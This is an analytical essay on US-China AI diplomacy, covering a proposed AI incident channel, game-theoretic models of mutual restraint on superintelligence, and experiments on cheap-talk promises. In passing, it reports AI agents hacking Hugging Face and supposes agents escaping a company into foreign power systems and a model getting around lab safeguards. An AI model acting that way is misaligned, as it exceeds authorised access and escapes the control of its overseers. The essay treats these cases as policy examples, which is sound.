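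These positions are closer than they look. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability sometimes comes close to building it, and would discuss only broader approaches if the details proved too risky. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in sharing the software that runs tests, or in working out how to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training data. For example, American scientists could explain how they keep a pathogen test reliable without handing over the questions.

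Even general conversation reveals information to a rival. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who say that safety talks give the US insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the US. Each government therefore has a reason to attend even if it doubts that the other will become safer, but also a reason to listen more than it talks.

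### The Moscow-Washington hotline

A warning usually gives away less than a research method, but it has to arrive quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to get through. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link for written messages between Washington and Moscow, and it opened that August.

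After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have taken the planes for an American intervention in the war, which would have been dangerous for both sides. Johnson didn't need to trust Kosygin to benefit from sending the message, and the Soviets could compare it with where the planes went.

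A direct line is of little use if nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an AI emergency.

### The US-China incident channel

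Bessent announced on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Within a week, both governments agreed to create a channel for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

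Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that this channel could be the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Sun thinks it requires the two sides to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other. It also requires designated contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A shared protocol of the kind Bucknall and colleagues recommend would help by defining an incident, setting how serious one must be before a government reports it, and listing what the report should contain.

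Lim and Kok note that the arrangement also leaves out companies. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company whose agents cause such an incident may be the first to learn of it, and a government can't warn a rival about an incident its own companies haven't told it about.

The US-China AI dialogue was supposed to help with some of this. The two countries held the first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the next was due by November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said that the meeting there would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

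The public results were slight. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The most specific outcome was the understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the phrase is very vague. By early December there was no public sign that the two governments had exchanged testing methods or settled how the incident channel would work. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen. The two governments may have made progress in private,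 and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Holding the dialogue within trade talks creates a problem because trade negotiators are used to making the kind of bargain Sheehan would refuse, such as trading safety for chips. That trade was tempting in November because the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met, as AsiaOne reports.

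### When a state would report its own accident

A government that reports its own accident admits to a weakness, which costs it E. The warning may also save it some harm, H, for example by persuading the rival not to retaliate for what looks like an attack. If the government stays silent, there is a probability q that the rival finds out anyway. The weakness then becomes known, and the government pays an additional penalty, P, for having hidden it. P might include the loss of the rival's own warnings in future. Reporting pays if

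E − H < q(E + P)

Suppose E is 10 and P is 5, and compare two accidents. In the first, AI agents escape from an American company and break into Chinese power companies. In the second, a model gets around its safeguards inside a laboratory, and the staff shut it down before it reaches anything outside.

| | Agents spread abroad | Failure inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that a warning saves the reporter (H) | 8 | 0 |
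| Chance that the rival finds out anyway (q) | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of reporting | 2 | 10 |
| Expected cost of silence | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values. The Americans have good reason to report the escaped agents, because Chinese engineers will probably find them and may think the United States sent them deliberately. The engineers can also check the warning against their own computer records. Reporting the laboratory failure would only expose weakness. With these numbers, the government wouldn't report it unless the chance of discovery were above two thirds.

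An accident that crosses a border may still go unreported if most of the harm falls on foreigners. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. An earlier warning would have helped Swedes prepare but done little for Soviet citizens, so H was small. The Soviet government may also have underestimated q. AI accidents could be easier to hide than fallout, because a victim who finds hostile software may not be able to tell where it came from.

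A rival may not believe a warning about escaped AI agents, because a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same warning to pass the attack off as an accident. The more the rival suspects this, the less likely a truthful warning is to prevent retaliation, and the less reason a government has to send one.

The incident channel will therefore probably carry reports of accidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway. These would still be valuable, since an early explanation could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But engineers could learn just as much from failures that a laboratory contained in time, and governments have the least reason to report those. After Chernobyl, governments set similar limits in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges them to report civilian accidents whose radiation may significantly affect another country,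 but not accidents with nuclear weapons.

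## Is mutual restraint in AI an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma?

A government can guard its model weights or report an accident whatever its rival does, but if it alone halts work on more powerful AI, its rival may build it first. The most ambitious proposals would stop both sides from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether such a halt could hold without an enforcer depends on what a government would do if it felt sure its rival would stop. In an assurance game it would stop too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead.

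Many people who write about AI assume that mutual restraint is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence seemed "extremely unstable" because each side would be too tempted to break out of an agreement.

### The trust dilemma argument

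*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the premises of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. The paper argues that anyone who accepts these premises should fear the race more than a joint halt, though it doesn't defend the premises themselves.

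A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leading state's data centres before that state finishes building superintelligence. It has less reason to attack if it can steal the research and keep up, but then the leader gains no decisive advantage. A race also makes loss of control more likely. The leader's systems would have to improve extremely quickly to overpower every other army, including those with advanced AI, and its engineers would have little time to learn how to control them. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, which could end democracy at home.

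Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone (C > T), but would rather build it than be at the mercy of a rival who had (R > S). They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

The argument works well against the view that states should race because superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, since the same power makes a mistake or a frightened rival more dangerous. But Katzke and Futerman also think that any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both sides prefer a halt. That conclusion depends on their assumption that states want to survive and don't want to dominate. If a government also wants to dominate, whether it prefers a halt depends on how large the risk is.

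### How confident each side must be

The payoffs of an assurance game determine how much confidence in its rival a side needs. Suppose p is the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth pC + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)R. The two are equal at the critical confidence,

p* = (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

A side does better by holding back than by racing if the probability that its rival will hold back is above p*, and worse if it is below. R − S is what a side loses by holding back while its rival races, and C − T is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back.

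Katzke and Futerman illustrate their game with C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, which gives a critical confidence of 1/(8 + 1), or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, each side should hold back even if it thinks the other will probably race.

The text clearly describes an assurance game, but the printed table gives a different one. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table gives a side 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, and neither side would need any confidence in the other. Katzke and Futerman probably printed the payoff pairs for those two outcomes in the wrong order.

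They also write that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens. The formula shows that this gap is not enough, and that a large loss from racing alone, compared with joint restraint, lowers the necessary confidence. If the payoff from racing alone (T) rises from 2 to 9.5, while joint restraint is still worth 10 and a joint race 1, the necessary confidence rises from 11 to 67 percent.

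In another of their examples, restraint requires much more confidence in the rival. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. To prefer restraint, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. The required confidence falls once the dangers of war and of tyranny at home are included. If building superintelligence carried a 60 percent chance of at least one of these disasters, 40 percent confidence would be enough.

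### Models in which racing always pays

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Making AI safer slows the growth of capability, so a country that does this loses security whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore cut safety as far as they can.

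Suppose racing adds one unit of capability. A country then gets T = 1 if it races alone, C = 0 if both countries hold back, R = 1 − ψ if both race, and S = −ψ if only its rival races. With ψ = 2, R is −1 and S is −2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With ψ = 0.5, a joint race is worth 0.5 to each country and joint restraint is worth nothing, so both are happy to race. Catalini and colleagues think that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a more distant one, and they leave catastrophe out of the payoffs. Their model therefore assumes that governments ignore catastrophe, and its results are not evidence that they would.

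Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does include catastrophe. Each side gets a value Y from surviving and a further value Z from full control over the future. If neither side gets ahead alone, each has a share χ of that control. The chance of catastrophe is q₀ if nobody races, q₁ if one side does and q₂ if both do. Racing costs c and pausing costs d. One side's payoffs are

- C = (1 − q₀)(Y + χZ) − d
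- T = (1 − q₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − q₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- S = (1 − q₁)Y − d

Gan's baseline sets Y = 1, Z = 4 and χ = 1/2. The risk is 10 percent if both sides hold back, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing costs c = 0.8 and restraint costs d = 0.2. Joint restraint (C) is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side, racing alone (T) is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, a joint race (R) is worth 1.0, and holding back alone (S) is worth 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better under joint restraint than in a joint race.

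Gan chose these illustrative numbers to study how much monitoring a pause would need, and says there is no evidence to guide the values given to survival and control. The baseline therefore isn't evidence that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, but the formulas show what would have to change for the game to stop being one.

### From one game to the other

Take Gan's baseline and raise only q₁, the risk that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. Racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint when

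5(1 − q₁) − 0.8 < 2.5

which means a risk above 34 percent. The prisoner's dilemma is then an assurance game, although the other inputs are the same.

Joint restraint is now possible but still fragile. At a risk of 38 percent, T is 2.3 and S is 0.42, so critical confidence is 0.58/(0.2 + 0.58), or about 74 percent. Each side would have to think its rival nearly three times as likely to hold back as to race. Gan assumes that a lone racer is never in more danger than two racers, which caps q₁ at 40 percent in this example. Even at that cap, critical confidence is 67 percent.

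If only q₂, the risk from a joint race, rises above about 53 percent, a joint race becomes worse than holding back alone, but racing alone is still the best outcome, so the game becomes chicken. Gan describes a related problem. In the scenario behind the article, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so a leader whose rival broke the pause would rather keep waiting than race in reply. Its threat to retaliate therefore isn't credible.

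The table shows what happens if the risk is the same whether one side races or both do. C stays at 2.5 throughout.

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | T | R | S | Game | Critical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game | 67% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Assurance game | 33% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Assurance game | 13% |
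| 75% | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.05 | Unilateral measure | None needed |

Support for joint restraint therefore depends heavily on why people expect a catastrophe. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be hard to control however carefully it was built will see nearly as much danger in developing it alone as in racing a rival, and so has reason to favour joint restraint. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from cutting corners under pressure will expect a country without competitors to be fairly safe, and may want their own country to develop it alone.

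*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar calculation with fewer inputs. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. If q is the probability of losing control, joint restraint is stable when qD > (1 − q)W. When D is nine times W, q must be above 10 percent. The threshold falls to 1 percent when D is 99 times W.

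The post was a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". That is roughly right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. Ash also stressed how terrible it would be to lose to a rival who had built the system in secret. The post correctly replies that the harm from losing doesn't affect whether racing alone is better than joint restraint. But it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will show restraint. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 20 percent and is nine times as bad as winning is good. The critical confidence is then 44 percent if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62 percent if losing is three times as bad.

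Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, give a more general condition. The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that goes slowly while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Acceleration by either side costs both of them h, through accidents, misuse or war. The expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting the harm, is

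g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than h, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If h is greater than g, they are in an assurance game, and the critical confidence formula reduces to g/h. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25 percent, then g is 2. With a shared harm (h) of 1.5, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 2.5, restraint becomes possible at 80 percent confidence, and with a harm of 8, it becomes possible at 25 percent.

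### A race already under way

None of this helps a government that feels certain its rival will race. In the RAND model, if the rival accelerates, both countries suffer the harm h whatever the government does. The government's choice therefore depends only on g, the better chance of finishing first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would strike the winner and the loser alike, so its size doesn't affect whether they choose to go first. The model therefore has a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, so Tan expects that smaller disasters along the way will not stop the race.

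Tan's result is compatible with the RAND report because, as Tan points out, Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to start a race, while Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. Whether the danger restrains a government thus depends on its confidence in the rival, and a government that is sure its rival will race will do the same, however frightening the forecasts. This also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. In Gan's baseline, a second racer doubles the risk, and when the risk with both racing passes 53 percent, a side would rather hold back even if its rival races.

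Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region: a large enough private liability, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive, and sharing the prize, which makes it less important to be first. A court could impose the liability on companies. Prize-sharing seems more realistic between states, though the loser would be relying on a promise from a winner it could no longer threaten.

Danger may also fail to restrain people if they can't escape it by stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms deciding how far to push a dangerous technology. If stopping removes the risk, a higher risk makes the race end sooner. If the risk from existing systems continues after a firm stops, a uniformly higher risk prolongs the race, because each firm has less of a future to protect. In that case, firms hold back according to how much danger the next step would add. A warning that the world is already in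 grave danger could therefore prolong the race, unless it also explains why going further would be worse.

### Rivals may not believe the same things

The same AI race can be an assurance game for one government and a prisoner's dilemma for another, depending on each government's beliefs about the catastrophe and the value of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called it "not zero". A probability of 10 percent is at the threshold of an assurance game for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. In Gan's baseline, the threshold is 34 percent.

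The threshold rises with the value of control, Z. If Z falls from 4 to 3, a lone racer's risk has to exceed only 29 percent to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If Z rises to 5, the risk has to exceed 37.5 percent. If Z is 6 or above, no risk up to Gan's limit of 40 percent is enough. A reader of the forum post raised a personal version of this problem, in which a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a fast race as the difference between dying and living for a very long time.

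Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, which is convenient but hides one of the main difficulties. Suppose American and Chinese leaders both privately put a lone racer's risk at 38 percent, so that each side needs 74 percent confidence in the other's restraint. The Americans, however, think there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese put the risk at only 20 percent and would race regardless. The Americans can then be at most 70 percent confident of Chinese restraint, which is below the 74 percent they need, so they should race. Both governments may end up racing, even though both wanted a joint halt, because one was unsure what the other believed.

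A government can't easily show which game it is playing by announcing its fears about AI, because one that privately sees little danger would still gain from convincing its rival to stop. In Gan's baseline, racing alone is worth 3.2 and a joint race only 1.0. Xi Jinping has mentioned the loss of control over AI in a speech, but the forum post's author doesn't know what to make of the remark.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, summarises research which found that a halt can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold today is a separate question, as the Leuven group recognises. The same distinction seems to apply to the trust dilemma argument, which shows that joint restraint could be self-enforcing between two governments if both are frightened enough and each knows that the other is, but not that the American and Chinese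 governments meet these conditions.

### A leader that prefers the race

In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, the two sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but a country with a large lead may prefer the race (R > C). If it expects to win and then stay on top, an agreement that preserves the balance of power would deprive it of that victory. Confidence that the rival would comply is then irrelevant, because the leader would rather race than have both sides stop.

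Some American thinking suggests this. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that believed it could gain such a lasting advantage would need a strong reason to accept parity.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate when a leader would sign an agreement rather than race. They value an agreement at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. The value of racing is the value of winning multiplied by the chance of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe. They consider it reasonable to value a win at up to 1.5 and to put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

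With those figures, a country with an even chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675 from racing, so it prefers the agreement. A leader with an 80 percent chance expects 1.08 and prefers the race. If it thought the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent instead of 10, it would expect 0.96 and sign. The country behind could also offer concessions. At the 10 percent risk, the agreement has to be worth only 8 percent more to the leader to match the race, so modest concessions might be enough.

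The result depends heavily on how much each state values winning. Aarne and Petrie note that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might value a win at between 2 and 10. At 3, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even an evenly matched race would be worth 1.35 to each side, and neither would want an agreement. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes racing look worse than it is, because most states, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI.

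Gan's formulas leave this case out because they give a side the same share of control in a race as under an agreement. Suppose a leader expected 90 percent of control from a race and half from an agreement, and valued control at 12 instead of 4. A joint race would then be worth 6.28 to the leader and joint restraint 6.1, so it would refuse an agreement. Its rival would badly want one, because it could expect only 10 percent of control from a race.

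### Close races and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies how much safety competing AI teams give up to finish first. According to Abraham and colleagues' summary, the outcome depends on the teams' capabilities, their hostility towards one another and what they know.

A simple model of a two-team race shows why a close race is dangerous. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Each 0.1 of safety slows a team by 0.1. The leader has a head start of 0.2, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would do so, because a nearly 30 percent chance of a good outcome is better than none. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above 0.2, the size of its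 head start, without being overtaken. With a head start of 0.6, it could choose 0.6.

Less hostility makes the same race safer. If a team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, a leader with a head start of 0.2 can raise its safety level to 0.4. Overtaking would then give the team behind a 20 percent chance of a safe win, which it values no more than a 40 percent chance of a safe win by the leader.

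The leader can make this calculation only if it knows the size of its lead. It cuts safety when it learns that the lead is small, and can be careful when it learns that the lead is large. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities made a disaster more likely in their model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) also compares races in which countries know more or less about each other's capabilities. According to Gan, its main question is how this uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk. Abraham and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation, so information doesn't always make things worse.

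In a close race, the team behind also has a motive to take risks with safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this. A government that holds its rival back to keep its lead could therefore make its own work safer but its rival's more reckless.

Whether restraint holds also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a race over many periods, in any of which somebody may build AGI. Until then, both countries earn returns from the AI they already have. If racing would lower those returns, perhaps by taking money away from useful products, restraint can hold even when g is greater than h. For example, if g exceeds h by 1 and restraint brings a country 0.2 more in each period before AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any period is below one in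 six. For companies, racing may well raise the interim returns, because a stronger model sells better, and this would add to the temptation to race.

Rivals that want to restrain themselves thus need information about each other's conduct more than about each other's progress. Evidence that a rival has stopped training can raise confidence above the critical level, but learning that the rival is only a month behind can make a nervous leader take fewer safety precautions. An inspector who visits a data centre may learn both whether training has stopped and how far the rival has got.

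## Can a promise alone bring rivals to restraint?

A government that cannot see inside its rival's data centres can still ask what the rival intends to do. The answer is usually cheap talk, which means messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. How far such a promise deserves belief depends on what the speaker gains if the listener believes it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that people act on what they hear, so a speaker who misleads a listener may suffer from the listener's mistake. The paper therefore disagrees both with economists who dismiss such messages because lying carries no direct penalty and with those who assume that people who can talk will agree on whatever suits them both.

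### Self-committing and self-signalling promises

Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who drive separately to dinner and want to eat at the same restaurant. Susan announces where she is going. Her announcement is self-committing because, if she thinks Roberto believes it, she will want to go there. It is also self-signalling because she would want him to believe it only if it were true, since a false announcement would leave her eating alone. Roberto can safely believe a promise with both properties.

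In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that promises restraint has no incentive to keep its promise, because if its rival believes it and holds back, it gets more from racing (T) than from holding back too (C). The rival also has no reason to believe the promise, since the side making it wants to be believed whatever it plans to do.

In an assurance game, a promise of restraint is self-committing, because a side whose rival believes the promise does better by holding back than by racing (C > T). Robert Aumann argued in 1990, using the following game, that this is not enough to secure restraint.

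| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Racing | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A rival learns nothing from a promise of restraint in this game, because the other side would make the promise whether it planned to race or to hold back. Either way, it gains from being believed. If it plans to race, it gets 8 when the rival believes it and holds back, and 7 when the rival races. If it plans to hold back, it gets 9 when the rival believes it and 0 when the rival races. The critical confidence is 7/8, or 87.5 percent, so a rival that was 60 percent confident before the promise is still 60 percent confident afterwards, and still races.

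Joint restraint is an equilibrium here, but Aumann concluded that an agreement to play it "cannot be considered self-enforcing". His objection applies whenever a side that races prefers its rival to hold back (T > R).

Joseph Farrell replied that much depends on when a side decides. If it has already chosen to race, Aumann is right. If it makes the promise first and chooses afterwards, it may reason that the rival will probably believe the promise, in which case keeping it is worth 9 and breaking it only 8. The side then keeps its promise because both sides expect promises to be believed. The payoffs allow that expectation but don't guarantee it.

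### Promising to pause AI development

A promise to pause AI development fits Aumann's description. In Gan's model of a pause, the payoff from racing alone (T) is higher than the payoff when both sides race (R), whatever numbers one puts in, because a lone racer gains more control at no greater risk. In the earlier case, where a 40 percent risk of catastrophe made the pause an assurance game, both governments may sincerely want to pause. But a government that has decided to keep training in secret would raise its payoff from 1.0 to 2.2 by persuading its rival to stop, so it would make the same promise as a sincere one.

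Farrell's reply helps less here than with a dinner or a laboratory game. A government that announces a pause may already have paid for a hidden data centre and ordered its engineers to continue. Even if it has not, its rival cannot know that the decision is still open.

A promise could be self-signalling if breaking it brought a penalty. Farrell and Rabin note that when one company invites another to limit output, the invitation would be believable if punishment left a cheat worse off than if nobody had colluded. In the example above, a government caught racing after a promise to pause might suffer a penalty of 3, beyond anything it would suffer for racing openly. If the chance of discovery is above 40 percent, the expected penalty exceeds the 1.2 gained by deception. A government that meant to race would then prefer to make no promise, so its rival could learn something from hearing one.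 But the promise no longer works alone, because the rival must have a good chance of discovering the breach.

Farrell and Rabin nevertheless suspected that talking would help two hunters a good deal in cooperating to hunt the stag. They noted that competition law forbids rivals to discuss prices even though an invitation to collude is not self-signalling, and that experiments generally support the ban.

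### Promises in the laboratory

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. Each participant played ten rounds, each with a random, anonymous partner. In some sessions, one player in each pair first completed a slip that read "I intend to play" by marking A or B. The partner read the slip, and then both chose. A stood for racing and B for restraint, though the participants saw only the letters.

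Charness used three versions of the assurance game. In all three, joint restraint paid each player 90 pesetas, racing alone paid 80 and joint racing paid 70. Restraint alone paid 50, 10 or 0, so critical confidence rose from two thirds to seven eighths. The version that paid 0 was Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten. As a control, other participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone paid 120.

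| Game | Senders who promised restraint | Promises that the sender kept | Rounds in which both held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no messages | – | – | 13–21% |
| Assurance game, promise before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice before promise | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When participants promised restraint in the assurance game before choosing, both sides held back in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, both sides held back in only 13 to 21 percent of rounds, depending on the version, and did so less often as the session went on. Promises worked about equally well in all three versions, though misplaced trust cost much more in some than in others. Aumann's claim that such a promise carries no information therefore doesn't describe how these participants behaved. Senders kept 94 percent of their promises,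 and no version required more than 87.5 percent confidence in the sender for restraint to be the better choice, so a receiver who wanted the most money was right to believe them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs reward a lie, senders promised restraint in 71 of 90 rounds and kept the promise in 7. Receivers held back in 6 of the rounds with a promise, and both sides held back in only one. (Charness's text puts cooperation after a promise at 12 percent for senders and 10 percent for receivers, but the printed counts give 10 and 8.) The written promise did not itself make people feel bound, so its success in the assurance game must have depended on that game's payoffs.

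Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. Some participants had to record their choice before they wrote the message, and their partners knew this. The payoffs were the same as in one of the earlier versions, but only 57 percent of senders' claims to have chosen restraint were now true. Critical confidence with those payoffs is 86 percent. At 57 percent, a receiver who trusts the message can expect about 56 pesetas, while one who ignores it and races can expect 76. Of six groups of six players, two held back almost every time, two soon raced almost every time, and two remained mixed. By the strictest statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from those without messages.

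This version is the closest to the AI case, because a government with a secret training run under way has already made its choice when it makes its promise.

Charness recounts that earlier experiments had given mixed results. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs play a similar game 22 times. In the second half, no pairs reached the best outcome without messages, but 53 percent did when one player could send a message and 90 percent did when both could. But in their game, a player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the partner did (T = R). That player had no reason to mislead the partner, so Aumann's objection did not apply.

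In an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), players who chose the safe action earned 900 if their partner took the risky action and 700 if not, which gave them a reason to mislead. Both players could send messages. They announced the risky, efficient action 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without messages. Even after both had announced it, players chose it only half the time, compared with 96 percent when Clark and colleagues repeated Cooper and colleagues' game. This is the best laboratory evidence for Aumann's view, because promises were much less effective when players could gain from deception.

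Yet when Charness ran a game in Barcelona with the same payoffs as Clark and colleagues, but let only one player send a message, both players chose the efficient action in 101 of 120 rounds. Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret, that handwriting may be more convincing than a computer message, or that students in the two experiments expected different things of one another. People with the same incentives believed promises in Barcelona but mostly ignored them in Clark and colleagues' experiment, so we can't predict from the payoffs alone whether Washington would believe Beijing.

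### What students can show about states

In Barcelona, breaking a promise in the prisoner's dilemma earned a player only 20 cents extra if the partner cooperated (at about 150 pesetas to the dollar), yet nine in ten senders broke theirs. If 20 cents is enough to overcome most people's dislike of lying, a lasting lead in AI should be enough to overcome a government's. Promises in a prisoner's dilemma therefore probably fail between states too.

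It is less certain that promises would work in an AI race as they did in the assurance game. Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change critical confidence, the confidence in a rival's restraint that each side needs to justify its own. But the payoffs in an AI race may also differ in size relative to one another. Suppose that in Charness's game a player who showed restraint while the other did not lost 1,000 instead of receiving 0 to 50. Critical confidence would rise to 99 percent, and a promise that people keep 94 percent of the time would no longer justify restraint. A government has payoffs of this kind if it believes that falling behind would end its independence.

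Unlike student subjects, states deal with each other for decades and have reputations to lose, which Charness thinks may help coordination outside the laboratory. Personal contact can also help. Dawes and colleagues found in 1977 that people who talked face to face contributed significantly more to a common good, even though each would have gained by keeping the money. A summit may therefore achieve more than a written statement, though a head of government is seldom free to act on a good impression alone.

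Charness also told everyone the payoffs, so each participant in the assurance game knew that their partner had nothing to gain by exploiting restraint. Rival governments don't know this about each other.

### Talks before an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each know their own cost of building a new weapon but not their rival's. Most governments would prefer that neither side arm. A few have costs so low that they would arm whatever their rival did.

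For example, suppose a government loses 12 if only its rival arms and gains 0.1, before costs, if only it arms. Its cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. In the letters used for the other games, C is 0, T is 0.1 minus the cost, R is minus the cost and S is −12. Only the one government in a hundred with a cost below 0.1 does better by arming against a rival that does not arm. The rest have the payoffs of an assurance game.

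Without talks, every government arms. A 1 percent chance of losing 12 makes governments with costs up to 0.22 arm in self-defence, so about 2 percent of governments will arm. Knowing this, governments with costs up to 0.36 arm as well, then those with costs up to 0.53, and so on until even the most peaceful arm. The same fear drives the householder and the burglar, except that here it comes from doubt about the other side's intentions rather than from a gun.

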